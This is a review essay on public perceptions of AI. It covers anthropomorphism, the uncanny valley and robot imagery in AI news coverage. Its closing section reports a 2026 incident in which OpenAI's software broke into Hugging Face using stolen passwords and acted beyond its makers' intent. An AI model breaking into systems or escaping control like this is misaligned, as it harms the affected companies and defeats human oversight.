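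Appearance and behaviour may affect these two judgements differently. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a paper about moving robots made of gelatin, cites one study in which robots that looked human were rated higher for experience, and another in which a robot's behaviour affected how much agency people perceived. If that pattern holds, a humanoid body mainly makes a machine seem able to feel, while its behaviour makes it seem to have goals. Misaligned AI is worrying because of its goals, so this would count against the idea that people need to see a robot body to understand the danger.

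Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 exchanges between people and language models. People found a model more humanlike when it seemed warm and seemed to understand what they were thinking. Its competence predicted how much they trusted it, but not how humanlike it seemed. A coding agent that does its job well and never makes small talk may therefore earn a lot of trust without seeming humanlike.

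Friendly conversation doesn't always make AI seem much more alive or human. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people spent several days chatting with an AI as they would with a friend, and a separate period writing a journal. After the chats they rated AI chatbots as slightly more lifelike (3.28 compared with 3.00), but not reliably more humanlike.

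Giving a machine a mind is not enough to make it frightening on screen. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who believed that robots could have conscious minds rated robots about as dangerous to human safety as other participants did (4.21 compared with 4.33). The believers saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive, but they also expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff.

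### The same AI as a robot and as software

Researchers can test what a body adds by giving people a robot and a bodiless system that do the same job. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies which found that a physical body strengthened people's perceptions of an agent, compared with a virtual version, and could improve people's performance on a task. Most of this research is about making robots better tutors or companions, so researchers measure qualities such as friendliness far more often than menace.

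*Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) asked participants to rate a robot and a disembodied software agent after using them. They found the software less sociable and less lifelike, but also 1.2 points less disturbing. This is the best support here for the idea that a robot makes AI seem more alarming. But the robot scored only 3.6 for disturbance, near the middle of the scale, and people can find a machine disturbing because it looks eerie rather than because it seems to mean harm.

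Biswas and Murray, in *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, got a different result when 71 people played rock-paper-scissors against Pepper, a humanoid robot, and against Alexa. People trusted the robot more, rating it 4.18 on average against 3.87 for Alexa, and said that its gestures made the game seem fairer. Some found Alexa occasionally manipulative. Pepper and Alexa are different products with different voices, so the body may not explain the whole difference. Pepper was also designed to look friendly, and people might have trusted a robot that looked like a steel skeleton less.

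Giving an AI an on-screen body doesn't reliably increase trust. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated emotional-support AI systems presented either as a voice alone or with a virtual human. Average trust was slightly higher for the voice alone, at 7.5 out of 10 compared with 7.05, but the ratings varied too widely for such a small gap to mean much. *If I Can See You* (2026) found that a virtual body could make an AI companion more comforting and easier to interpret, but could also feel intrusive.

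Some of the disagreement may come from the way researchers present robots. Hindi (2026) points out in *Do robots need bodies?* that many robot studies show participants a video or simulation instead of a robot in the room. The University of Michigan researchers she writes about answer the title's question with "it depends". A study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute could distinguish the effect of a robot's shape from the effect of having it nearby, because it compared a robot in the room, the same robot projected on a screen, a software agent on a nearby laptop and a software agent on a large screen further away.

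People can also feel threatened by a machine's abilities when it has no body. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke found that people feared for their status after working with a machine that does job-related tasks better than humans. This happened both when 104 people worked with a small humanoid robot in a laboratory and when 589 people worked online with a simulated AI. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which machine was more threatening.

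The closest test of suspicion about motives was an experiment by Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in which a human or a robot, either physically present or on a screen, offered people a cookie or a cookie with money. People were less likely to accept the cookie with money, because they suspected a catch. They suspected the robot as well as the human, whether the robot was in the room or on the screen. The robot on the screen still looked like a robot, so the experiment can't show how people would react to the same offer in an email.

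## The uncanny valley: the hypothesis and its tests

People can find a machine unpleasant to look at without suspecting its motives. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, proposed that our liking for robots rises as they become more humanlike, drops sharply when they look almost human, and rises again as they become indistinguishable from people. English speakers call the drop the uncanny valley. It might explain why film robots frighten audiences, but it seems to fit the best-known one poorly, because that robot is a bare metal skeleton and doesn't look almost human.

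### Mori's graph

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the English translation Mori authorised, plots affinity against human likeness. An industrial robot sits near the origin because it has no face or legs and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. The curve then falls below zero. Near the bottom is a realistic artificial hand, which can pass for a real one until someone shakes it and feels its cold, limp grip. On the far side, the curve climbs past the puppets of traditional Japanese theatre to a healthy person. Mori admitted that these puppets don't look very human up close, but he thought audiences sat too far away to notice and became absorbed in the story.

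Mori expected movement to make the hills higher and the valley deeper. He considered a walking corpse eerier than a still one, and he imagined a craftsman seeing the mannequins in his workshop start to move at night. He also thought small faults in timing could spoil an effect, as when the smile of a robot built for the 1970 exposition in Osaka turned creepy at half speed.

Mori's essay reports no experiment, and the axes of its graph have no units. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Kageki (2012), Mori called the valley an intuition. He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the electronic hands of the time gave him the same feeling. No robot yet looked human. He meant the essay as advice to designers to aim no further than the first hill, and he said that it got no response when it appeared. Researchers outside Japan began to take it up after a robotics conference in 2005.

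*No Place for Robots* (Robertson, 2020) compared the graph that most English readers know with Mori's Japanese original and found that the translators had redrawn it. Mori's simpler graph showed only a toy robot and a puppet, with nothing in the valley. His fuller one put a physically disabled person in the valley, whom the English version leaves out. Robertson suggests the translators may have omitted the person out of respect. But the omission also makes the curve look more like a law of nature and less like one man's reactions.

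Mori labelled the vertical axis *shinwakan*, a word he made up. Researchers have translated it as familiarity, likability, comfort, warmth and affinity. According to Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*, Karl MacDorman produced the first English version of the essay in 2005, between one and two in the morning, and was dismayed when people began to rely on it. He thinks *shinwakan* means something like the sense of being in another person's presence, and that the uncanny feeling comes when that sense breaks down.

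The choice of word affects what an experiment measures. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, point out that "familiarity" doesn't fit Mori's graph, because the curve goes below zero. If zero familiarity means that something is completely new, nothing can be less familiar than that. "Likability" has a different problem, because people can dislike a robot that isn't eerie and like a character that is. Diel and colleagues give the example of the conductor in *The Polar Express* (2004), played by Tom Hanks, who can arouse warm feelings even though the animation makes him look uncanny.

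### Blended faces and real robots

Researchers also have to decide how to vary human likeness. One method is morphing, in which a computer blends a picture of a robot with a picture of a person in small steps. This gives exact control over the proportions of the blend, but it may also introduce flaws. If the two faces don't line up, a blend can have two noses, which people would dislike however humanlike the face was.

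The pictures at each end also matter. Diel and colleagues found that morphing studies tended to miss the valley when they blended a human face with a computer-generated face of the same shape. In one such study, liking rose all the way to the human end. Studies that blended people with robots, animals or cartoons were more likely to find a valley. A narrow range of faces may leave the valley out, or blending very different faces may produce ugly pictures.

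Mathur and Reichling avoided much of this problem in *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016) by using real robots. They gathered 80 robot head shots from the internet, according to MindBlog (2015), and also made a series of six images in which a robot changed into a human. The head shots had to show the full face from the front or at a slight angle, with no other body parts. People rated each face from −100 to 100 on how mechanical or human it looked and on how likeable it was. Likeability ratings followed Mori's curve in both sets of pictures.

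Mathur and Reichling also had people play an investment game in which players decided how much money to entrust to each robot. The results suggested that the valley might subtly affect trust. But when Diel and colleagues calculated the size of this effect, it wasn't statistically significant, so the study is much better evidence about liking than about trust.

Other researchers have repeated the main result. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, used a larger version of the same picture set with 207 volunteers. They rated how pleasant or creepy it would be to meet each robot in an everyday situation, such as asking it a question at a museum information desk. Yamaguchi then fitted curves to the ratings, starting with a straight line and adding terms only when they made the fit significantly better. A curve that rises, falls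 and rises again needs at least three terms:

liking = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³

Here *x* is human likeness, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the ratings. The ratings again formed a valley.

Participants who rate robots may guess what the researcher hopes to find. Yamaguchi therefore showed other participants a robot's face briefly before a word such as "happy" or "agony", and asked them only whether the word was positive or negative. A face that people like should speed up answers to positive words and slow down answers to negative ones. The difference in speed gave each of 50 robots a score without asking anyone's opinion of it. These scores also formed a valley, as did those from a second, similar test.

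Yamaguchi recruited only people aged 18 to 40, because an earlier study with the original 80 faces had found no valley among older adults. Mori wrote as if everyone would react the same way. If older people don't, the effect may depend partly on experience or on eyesight good enough to notice what is wrong with a face.

### How large the effect is

Diel and colleagues combined 72 studies from 56 papers. They measured each effect by dividing the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied. Across 247 effects the average was 1.01, which researchers conventionally call large. Some of their other averages are more informative:

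| What Diel and colleagues averaged | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, without two outliers | 1.01 | 0.80 to 1.22 |
| After dropping the 66 least precise effects | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.85 |
| Distorted faces | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
| Existing robots and characters | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| Existing robots and characters, standardised pictures | 0.82 | −0.12 to 1.77 |
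| Morphed pictures | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |
| The drop from mechanical to almost human | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| The climb from almost human to human | 1.34 | 1.10 to 1.57 |

The fall to 0.68 matters because small studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Diel and colleagues also had to leave out 26 eligible studies that gave too little information to calculate an effect size, mostly when the result wasn't significant. A further check, based on how far below the usual threshold the significant results fell, suggested that the effect is real. The true average is probably smaller than 1.01 but unlikely to be zero.

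The last two rows bear most directly on Mori's idea. People generally prefer humans to dolls and robots, so the climb to the human end would be steep even without a valley. The distinctive part of the hypothesis is the drop, in which people like an almost human figure less than a plainly mechanical one, and that effect is about half as large. Diel and colleagues add that questions about liking are particularly bad at detecting it, because even an eerie android can seem more lifelike and less strange than a novel machine. They recommend asking whether a figure is eerie or creepy.

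Some of the evidence is thin, as the row for standardised pictures shows. Pictures of existing robots usually differ in lighting, expression and camera angle as well as in human likeness. Only three studies with usable results used set rules to choose such pictures, and their average effect could be zero. Only one paper in the analysis tested encounters with physical robots, and it found no significant effect.

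Newer studies haven't settled the matter. Robophilosophy's *The Uncanny Social Robot* reports an online experiment, presented in 2024, in which liking and trust fell and uncanniness rose, all linearly, as robots became more humanlike. The second rise in liking that the hypothesis predicts may have been missing because none of the robots was humanlike enough, but the first rise was missing too. By contrast, *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* found that ratings of liking and friendliness dipped for androids, which are robots built to look like real people. On most questions, people rated the androids closer to other robots than to humans, as one would expect if ratings fall less from other robots to androids than they rise from androids to humans.

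Researchers don't always design tests that could reveal a valley. In a 2026 experiment, *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots*, 40 people compared a humanoid robot made for medical training with an on-screen character and rated the robot better on almost everything except friendliness. This is useful to someone choosing between the two, but a test needs at least three figures to find a valley, one at the low point and one on each side.

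There are also few very humanlike robots to test. When Robertson wrote in 2020, androids were mostly seated machines in laboratories, museums and department stores, with a hidden operator controlling the face. She argues that the eerie feeling probably lasts only a second or two, until the observer realises what the android is. She draws on a finding that people needed about two seconds to recognise a slightly moving android as a machine. But that finding is about recognition, and someone may still feel uneasy long after recognising a wax figure.

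### Why almost human figures might be unpleasant

A 2015 review by Jari Kätsyri and colleagues broke Mori's proposal into claims that researchers could test separately. As *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* summarises them, one is that any way of making something more human will produce the curve, another is that corpses and zombies will seem worse than other figures, and a third is that movement will increase affinity. The first claim is already doubtful, because blends of two faces with the same shape often produce no valley. Kätsyri and colleagues found better support for an explanation based on mismatched features.

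A mismatch occurs when some parts of a figure look more human than others, such as realistic skin around glassy eyes. People have a lifetime's practice at looking at faces, so they notice small faults in one that is nearly right. Diel and colleagues describe experiments that fit this explanation. People tolerated odd facial proportions less when a face looked more human, and the same exaggerated expression seemed stranger on a realistic face than on a crude one. A cartoon character can therefore have enormous eyes that would look horrible in a photograph. However, the average effect wasn't significant in the studies that created mismatches directly by swapping features between faces, which doesn't fit the explanation as well.

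In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested predictions from nine theories and favoured a closely related explanation called configural processing. We recognise a face partly from the arrangement of its features, such as the distance between the eyes, so a face can look wrong even if each feature is normal. This would explain why the table's studies of distorted faces found such strong effects.

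Another theory attributes the discomfort to the difficulty of categorizing a figure, such as deciding whether a face is a robot's or a person's. If so, the hardest faces to classify should be the most unpleasant. Yet *Persistence of the uncanny valley* cites experiments in which ambiguous blends close to the human end of the scale produced positive feelings. *Understanding the Uncanny* describes a study that tried to separate the effect of ambiguity from that of unusual features. The 72 participants looked at pictures of 60 robots and humans, and were averse both to those that were hard to classify and to those with unusual features. Ambiguity may therefore add to the effect, but a figure can be unpleasant without it.

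Mori suspected that the uncanny valley came from an instinct for self-preservation. He thought this instinct protected us from dangers close at hand, such as corpses, rather than from storms and floods. Some later researchers proposed more specifically that a pale, stiff figure sets off the disgust that keeps us away from disease. People's ratings of eeriness are more closely related to fear and disgust than to anxiety. But Diel and colleagues found no reliable effect in ratings of how repulsive figures were. The absence of the valley among older adults is also hard to explain if the cause is an instinct to avoid infection, since they have more reason to fear infection than the young.

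Pictures of animals can also produce the effect. Across four studies, Diel and colleagues found an average effect of 1.94, larger than the average for any method in the table. This suggests that a figure can look disturbingly wrong without closely resembling a human. Disease avoidance remains a possible explanation, since animals also carry diseases.

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, combine mismatch and ambiguity in one mathematical model. They treat liking as the opposite of surprise, where surprise is high if a figure is improbable as a member of its category. With two categories, the idea is roughly:

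liking = −[P(robot) × surprise as a robot + P(human) × surprise as a human]

P(robot) and P(human) are the probabilities that an observer gives to each category after seeing the figure. If the observer is certain that a welding arm is a robot, P(human) is zero. The arm would be very surprising as a human, but this adds nothing to total surprise because it is multiplied by zero. Total surprise is low because the arm is a fairly typical robot. A face halfway between robot and human is unusual for either category, so surprise is high whichever category the observer thinks is more likely.

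Honda and colleagues tested part of the model by blurring some of the morphed faces that people rated. Blur makes the evidence less precise, so an odd face should be less surprising. As predicted, the dip in familiarity ratings became shallower. The result supports the idea that people must see a fault clearly to mind it. It doesn't show that surprise is the whole cause, because blurring would also hide signs of illness.

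### Machines that seem to feel

Another explanation depends less on appearance than on the mind people perceive behind it. In 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people are unnerved by machines that seem to have conscious experiences and by humans who seem to have none. Some participants watched videos of an android, some read about a supercomputer and some saw a photograph of a man. Diel and colleagues report that both the conscious machine and the unfeeling person produced the effect, and that another team replicated the findings in 2020.

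The supercomputer is the hardest case for theories about mismatched faces, since it had no face. In 2017 Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler also reported unease at an apparent machine mind. They showed people a conversation between two virtual characters. The characters seemed eeriest to viewers who believed an autonomous AI was producing the characters' emotional responses. Everyone saw the same conversation, so appearance alone can't explain the difference. Researchers sometimes call this reaction the uncanny valley of mind.

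Some uncanny reactions also appear to happen too quickly for much thought about minds. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, cites an experiment in which people found humanlike robots about as eerie after seeing them for a twentieth of a second as after three seconds. He favours explanations based on perception, but says that attributing a mind to the figure may strengthen the feeling. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if "uncanny" covers more than one reaction. People may feel uneasy for different reasons when they glimpse a badly made face and when they read a paragraph about a suffering computer.

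MacDorman's article translates a story told by the playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon, who died in 1724, that could illustrate either reaction. A court lady can't meet the man she loves, so she orders a wooden statue that copies him down to the pores of his skin and the number of his teeth. When she sees it, she finds it vacant and eerie, and soon throws it out. MacDorman thinks Chikamatsu and Mori were describing the same phenomenon. But the statue has no visible fault, and on Mori's graph such an exact copy should have been near the second hill. Its only stated defect is that it has no soul, though its lack of movement might have been enough to make it eerie.

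Bodiless AI could cause the kind of unease Gray and Wegner studied, since a program can claim to feel pain without having a face. HAL's plea for its life in *2001* may disturb people partly for this reason. But people would get no such warning from an AI agent that never mentioned its feelings, whatever its goals.

### The T-800 with and without its skin

The steel skeleton in *The Terminator* is hard to place on Mori's graph. It has the metal and motors of the industrial robot, but its general shape is closer to that of the toy robot. Mori says people like a metal arm covered in bolts better once it has skin and some fleshy plumpness. On that reasoning, the T-800 without its skin should be less appealing than a friendly humanoid robot, but well short of the valley.

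Yet the T-800's skeleton also has a human skull and teeth. Mori put a corpse and the mask of an emaciated ghost in his valley, and a zombie at the bottom of the curve for moving things. A walking skeleton resembles a zombie much more than it resembles a toy. A single scale of human likeness has no place for a figure that is mechanical in material and human in anatomy. The hypothesis doesn't explain much about the T-800 if someone can place it in the valley because it frightens people, but would have placed it on the first hill if people had found it lovable.

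The uncanny valley hypothesis may also not be needed to explain why a steel skeleton is frightening. People feared skeletons long before anyone built a robot, and even a plastic one would be alarming if it moved. To test what the metal adds, researchers could film three figures making the same movements: an ordinary skeleton, a steel skeleton, and a steel robot with a smooth head. If viewers found the steel skeleton eerier than both of the others, the mixture of machine and corpse would be a plausible cause.

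The disguised T-800 has the opposite difficulty, because Arnold Schwarzenegger's face is a real human face. The robot's appearance places it on the second hill, and most people it meets in the film take it for a man. Schwarzenegger's stiff movements and flat voice might push it towards the valley, like the smile at half speed. The audience also knows there is a machine underneath, but this would cause the unease Gray and Wegner describe only if the T-800 seemed to feel something, and in the first film it seems to feel nothing. It is closer to their unfeeling person, which they also found to be unnerving.

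Mori's hypothesis fits best in between, when damage has torn away part of the robot's face and a red lens shows in a human eye socket. The features clash, the face is otherwise realistic, and the viewer sees it clearly. But mixing human and machine features isn't enough by itself to make a figure uncanny. Ava in *Ex Machina* has a woman's face and transparent arms, and Caleb finds the combination attractive. Diel and colleagues make the general point that departing from the human norm isn't always uncanny and sometimes makes a figure more appealing.

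Most of the experiments also ask people to rate still pictures or short clips of figures that do nothing threatening, while the T-800 spends most of the film trying to kill someone. Audiences would fear any machine that did this, whatever it looked like. A newspaper picture of the skeleton doesn't show the chase, so any fear has to come from how the skeleton looks or from the reader's memory of the film.

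## Counts of the pictures used in AI news

How much a robot's appearance matters in the news depends partly on how often newspapers print pictures of robots. Critics say newspapers do this all the time, but for years the critics relied mainly on examples. In *The robot or the brain?* (2022), Lock called the evidence anecdotal and said that content analyses of AI images were lacking. A few researchers have since published counts, which at first seem to contradict each other.

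### Six German newspapers and magazines

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from 589 print articles in six national publications, including the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The study included only illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle. The articles were from 2019 and the twelve months from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

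Three coders recorded what each image contained. Their agreement on objects and other basic features ranged from 0.74 to 1 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People made up 44 per cent of the pictured objects in 2019 and 45 per cent in the later period. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Most of the people pictured were mentioned in the articles, such as a scientist who had built a system or a manager whose company was selling one.

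Robots didn't dominate the pictures used in AI news in these six titles. The number of robot pictures did rise, from about 35 to 67, because the titles printed more than four times as many AI images in the later period. Even then, someone who read all six would have seen only a little over one robot a week.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT changed how journalists imagined AI, from a humanlike robot to an ordinary computer program. ChatGPT and chips were the two most common computer images in the later period. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't ask any journalists, and comparing two periods can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in what the papers covered.

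### A percentage of what?

The figures of 16 and 7 per cent are shares of objects, and one image can contain several objects. *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024) limits coders to noting each main type of object once per image. A row of ten robots counts as one robot, and a woman shaking hands with a robot counts as one human and one robot. The counts can therefore be used to work out how many images contained a robot, which is closer to what a reader would notice.

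| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Pictured objects | 219 | 1,009 |
| Images with a robot | about 35 | 67 |
| Robots as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Robots as a share of images | about 23% | 10% |
| Images that depict AI itself | about 56 | about 154 |
| Robots as a share of those, at most | about 63% | about 44% |

The last two rows show what editors choose when they want to depict AI itself rather than a person connected with it. The coders gave each image one code for its main subject, such as AI, the people involved or the author of the article. AI accounted for 37 per cent in 2019 and 23 per cent in the later period, apparently as shares of images. Dividing the number of images with robots by the number coded as AI gives about 63 per cent for 2019 and about 44 per cent for the later period. Dividing 16 by 37 would give 43 per cent for 2019, but the 16 per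 cent is a share of objects rather than images.

These are upper limits, because some robots probably appeared in images that the coders classed as pictures of people, such as a photograph of an engineer beside her robot. The coding rule also favours robots, because an image counted as depicting AI only if a viewer could guess the subject with almost no help from the text. That is easy with a humanoid robot but might not be possible with a photograph of a data centre.

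The critics and the German count may both be right about different things. These editors usually printed a photograph of a person rather than try to picture AI. When they pictured AI, they may have chosen a robot more than half the time in 2019, and less often after ChatGPT's release.

### Robots beside articles about chatbots

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also compared the pictures with the type of AI in each article and found no striking mismatch. Robots were relatively common with articles about reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that engineers often use for robots. Robots made up only 8.3 per cent of the pictures with articles about generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators.

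Few articles on generative AI were illustrated with a robot, which is reassuring. But a large share of the robots still seem to have illustrated software that has no robot body, because the papers wrote about that software so often. Generative AI came up 446 times in the later period, and about 37 of those cases (8.3 per cent) had a picture of a robot. That is more than half the number of robots in the whole sample for that period, though the overlap is uncertain because articles could count under more than one type of AI.

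The match with reinforcement learning is also loose, because developers use the method to train game-playing programs as well as robots. The codebook has separate entries for games and robotics under reinforcement learning. Judged only by the broader category, a picture of a robot above an article about a game-playing program would count as suitable.

### Why other counts found more robots

*The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used images from AITopics, a website that collects articles about AI. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, the study found that images of robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

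Zhai and colleagues sorted pictures with software rather than human coders. A neural network called ResNet50 turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features, and a second program grouped pictures with similar numbers. They based their conclusions on ten of these groups. Software can process far more pictures than three people could, but it puts a picture of a woman with a robot into only one group, whereas the German coders recorded both. If pictures of people were split among several groups, such as portraits and crowds, robots could be the largest group even if more pictures showed people.

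The different time periods explain only part of the conflict, since both studies cover 2019. The choice of outlets may explain more. The German outlets are national newspapers and magazines that can send a photographer to meet a scientist, while a collection of online articles may include many sites that can't. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues complain that the paper by Zhai and colleagues doesn't list all its outlets and their countries or explain its automatic coding in detail, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

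A third count, by Kong in 2019, fits the German results better. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that people appeared in 72 per cent of the AI images Kong examined from the *New York Times* and 85 per cent of those from *China Daily*. These are shares of images, unlike the German figures of 44 and 45 per cent. Counted the same way, people appeared in roughly 64 per cent of the German images in 2019 and 68 per cent later. Kong's images were news photographs, which would favour people because a photographer needs something real to photograph. The photographs that did show AI usually showed it as a humanoid robot.

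None of these three counts is limited to articles about danger, which matter most for the picture of AI as a metal killer. If 20 out of 100 articles were about the dangers of AI, and robots illustrated 10 of those and none of the others, robots would appear in only 10 per cent of all the articles but half of those about danger. In *Robots and Code*, Krause (2024) examined articles about AI risks that German quality media published between January and September 2024. Krause observes that robots, androids and computer code appear in recent coverage of AI, particularly in articles about its potential dangers. This suggests that robots may be more common in those articles than an overall average indicates. But Krause worked with selected articles, so the study is better evidence of how editors use such pictures than of how often they use them.

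Krause's articles are also the most recent in this group, but even they date from before AI agents were in wide use. Newspapers may have changed their pictures again by 2026, in either direction.

### Humanoid, threatening or from the film

People who complain about "Terminator pictures" may mean pictures of any humanoid robot, pictures of a robot that looks dangerous, or stills from the films. A humanoid robot can be harmless, like a white plastic one waving at a child, and a threatening machine such as a military drone may have no human shape. Only a few pictures show the Terminator's steel skeleton.

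The German codebook provides a rough measure of human shape only. Its "cyborg" category covered 80 per cent of the robots in 2019 and 97 per cent later. But the category includes robotic arms and artificial limbs as well as humanlike robots, so fewer than 97 per cent of the robots may have had a head and legs.

The count has no category for threatening-looking robots or for the Terminator. A still from the film above an article on chatbots would be counted as a humanoid robot, the same as the one waving at the child. But only 10 per cent of the later images contained any robot, so Terminator stills must have made up less than that, and probably much less. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges that some articles carry a still of one of the film's robots, but this does not show that editors use them often.

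In the German data, the coders also recorded whether each picture, with its caption and headline, dealt with the social risks of AI. The share dealing with these risks rose from 26 to 39 per cent between the two periods. Researchers could check whether the robots appeared mostly in these pictures. If they did, the critics' complaint would be stronger than the overall figures suggest.

A new study could ask coders whether each robot has a human shape, whether it looks threatening, and whether it comes from a particular film. They would probably disagree most about whether it looks threatening. In the German study, coders agreed least on whether a picture and its text presented AI as an opportunity, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 means they always agreed. A codebook could make threat easier to judge by listing specific signs, such as a weapon, red eyes or bared teeth.

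### Where editors find the robots

Editors who have no photograph of a relevant person often use a stock image, a ready-made picture that a library licenses to many customers. The Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, an interview with the Oxford design researcher Maggie Mustaklem, opens with two pictures that readers are likely to remember from AI news: a robot with eerie human features and lines of code on a blue background. The journalist who wrote it admits having used such images. Mustaklem compares putting a robot above an article on language models to illustrating a story about apples with a pear.

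The comparison is fair, but it makes the editor's job sound easier than it is. An editor can find a photograph of an apple in seconds, but a language model has no appearance to photograph, and a picture of its chat window may look much like the picture on last week's article.

Stock libraries make robots the easy choice. Many contributors earn little from each sale, so it makes sense for them to produce more of what already sells and label it with the words customers type. An editor with half an hour left searches for "artificial intelligence", finds robots near the top of the results and licenses one. Search engines then have another page that pairs a robot with those words, so the next editor sees even more robots.

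This account explains how the habit of illustrating AI news with robots could continue even if nobody believed that chatbots had bodies. It also partly explains the critics' impression of the news. Better Images of AI, a project that offers alternative pictures, invites people to search for "AI images" and notice the pattern. They will see many robots, but search results show which pictures are available, including many that no newspaper printed.

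But the supply of pictures doesn't fully determine which ones editors use. The share of robots in the German titles fell by more than half between the two periods, although the picture libraries still had plenty of them. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also cite research suggesting that journalists may care less about exactly what a picture shows than about its composition, emotion or symbolism. If so, an editor may choose a robot picture because it makes the page striking, even while knowing that it is inaccurate.

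Getty Images, one of the largest stock libraries, argues in *From Humanoid to Human* for showing people and criticises the habit of making humanoid robots white. Getty has a commercial interest in this advice because it would sell the replacement pictures. Pictures of people also have their own stereotypes. Getty's analysis of images used by European technology companies found that women were 33 per cent less visible than men in programming and IT jobs. In the German sample, the share of men among the people pictured rose from 50 to 62 per cent as robots became less common.

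### What image generators draw

Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) report that news and other non-fiction media increasingly use pictures made with AI. DW's *The visual AI revolution that isn’t yet* describes a more cautious change, with some newsrooms using image generators for limited purposes, such as replacing generic stock photographs.

An image generator learns from existing pictures and the words that accompany them, so it won't necessarily produce anything less familiar. If most pictures labelled "artificial intelligence" show a robot, the generator will tend to draw one when asked for artificial intelligence. AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) warns of a closed loop in which machine-made stock images repeat the established style and leave less room for alternatives.

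*Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports that Stable Diffusion, soon after its release in 2022, put humanoids in more than 90 per cent of the images it produced for prompts about AI. That result comes from one old program and is weak evidence about the generators of 2026. In a more recent example from AIhub, someone asked ChatGPT in January 2025 for an image of artificial intelligence, and it drew a metallic humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain. So at least one newer system still produced such a picture, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

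Anyone could run a better test fairly cheaply by giving several current image generators the same neutral request a hundred times each and counting the humanoids. Headlines from real articles would also be worth trying as requests, since an editor is more likely to ask for a picture about a hospital's new scheduling software than for "artificial intelligence".

The German count can't show how many published pictures were made with AI, because the codebook required coders to treat an AI-made picture as a photograph if they couldn't tell the difference and the article didn't label it as AI-made. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues recommend studying such pictures separately.

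### Is the text as frightening as the pictures?

People who complain about robots in the news often also complain that journalists make AI sound terrifying. Researchers interested in AI for health care coined the phrase "Terminator Syndrome" for a version of this belief, the conviction that negative news coverage, supposedly full of Terminator imagery, is to blame for public concern about AI. They worried that AI developers who believed this would avoid talking to journalists and the public.

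The researchers ran news coverage of AI from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that rates how positive or negative a text's wording is. They found no support for the belief that the coverage was generally negative. The result counts against sweeping complaints about the press, but it doesn't show how often a metal skeleton appeared above the text, since a cheerful article can have a frightening picture. Software that rates wording can also miss the point of a passage, because an article might describe a new weapon in admiring terms and still alarm its readers.

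Other studies of text give a broadly similar impression. *A topic analysis of German media coverage of AI*, by Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, used software to sort 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 by subject. Its full title begins "Everything, but hardly any science fiction". *The guarded engagement loop* cites a study of AI headlines worldwide, which found that most were neutral and that more of the rest were negative than positive. Outlets in richer countries framed AI negatively about 24 per cent of the time. Coverage may also have become more negative since 2018 because there have been more real incidents to report.

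### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed one of those incidents, in which its software had broken into another company, Hugging Face, the Associated Press published a long article that WTOP, a Washington news station, carried on its website. The article opens with the concession that James Cameron "did warn us", and describes "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026.

The article refers to the film's computer network, Skynet, rather than its robot skeleton. It presents Skynet as something like a forecast of a system that acts in ways its makers didn't expect, but says plainly that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. The comparison is reasonable because neither Skynet at the start of its war nor OpenAI's software had a robot body. But the writer soon turns to creatures with bodies, such as the alien queen who learns to use a lift in *Aliens* and the dinosaurs that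 open a door in *Jurassic Park*. These examples make escape easy to understand, though software that uses stolen passwords doesn't physically leave a cage.

The article also shows how loosely people apply names from the films, using the same film to describe both a database and a weapon. It quotes an internet user who said Skynet had arrived under the name Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The software helps people choose targets, and the Israeli military says its analysts check those targets independently. By contrast, Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, was referring to machines that could kill without human control when he spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum."

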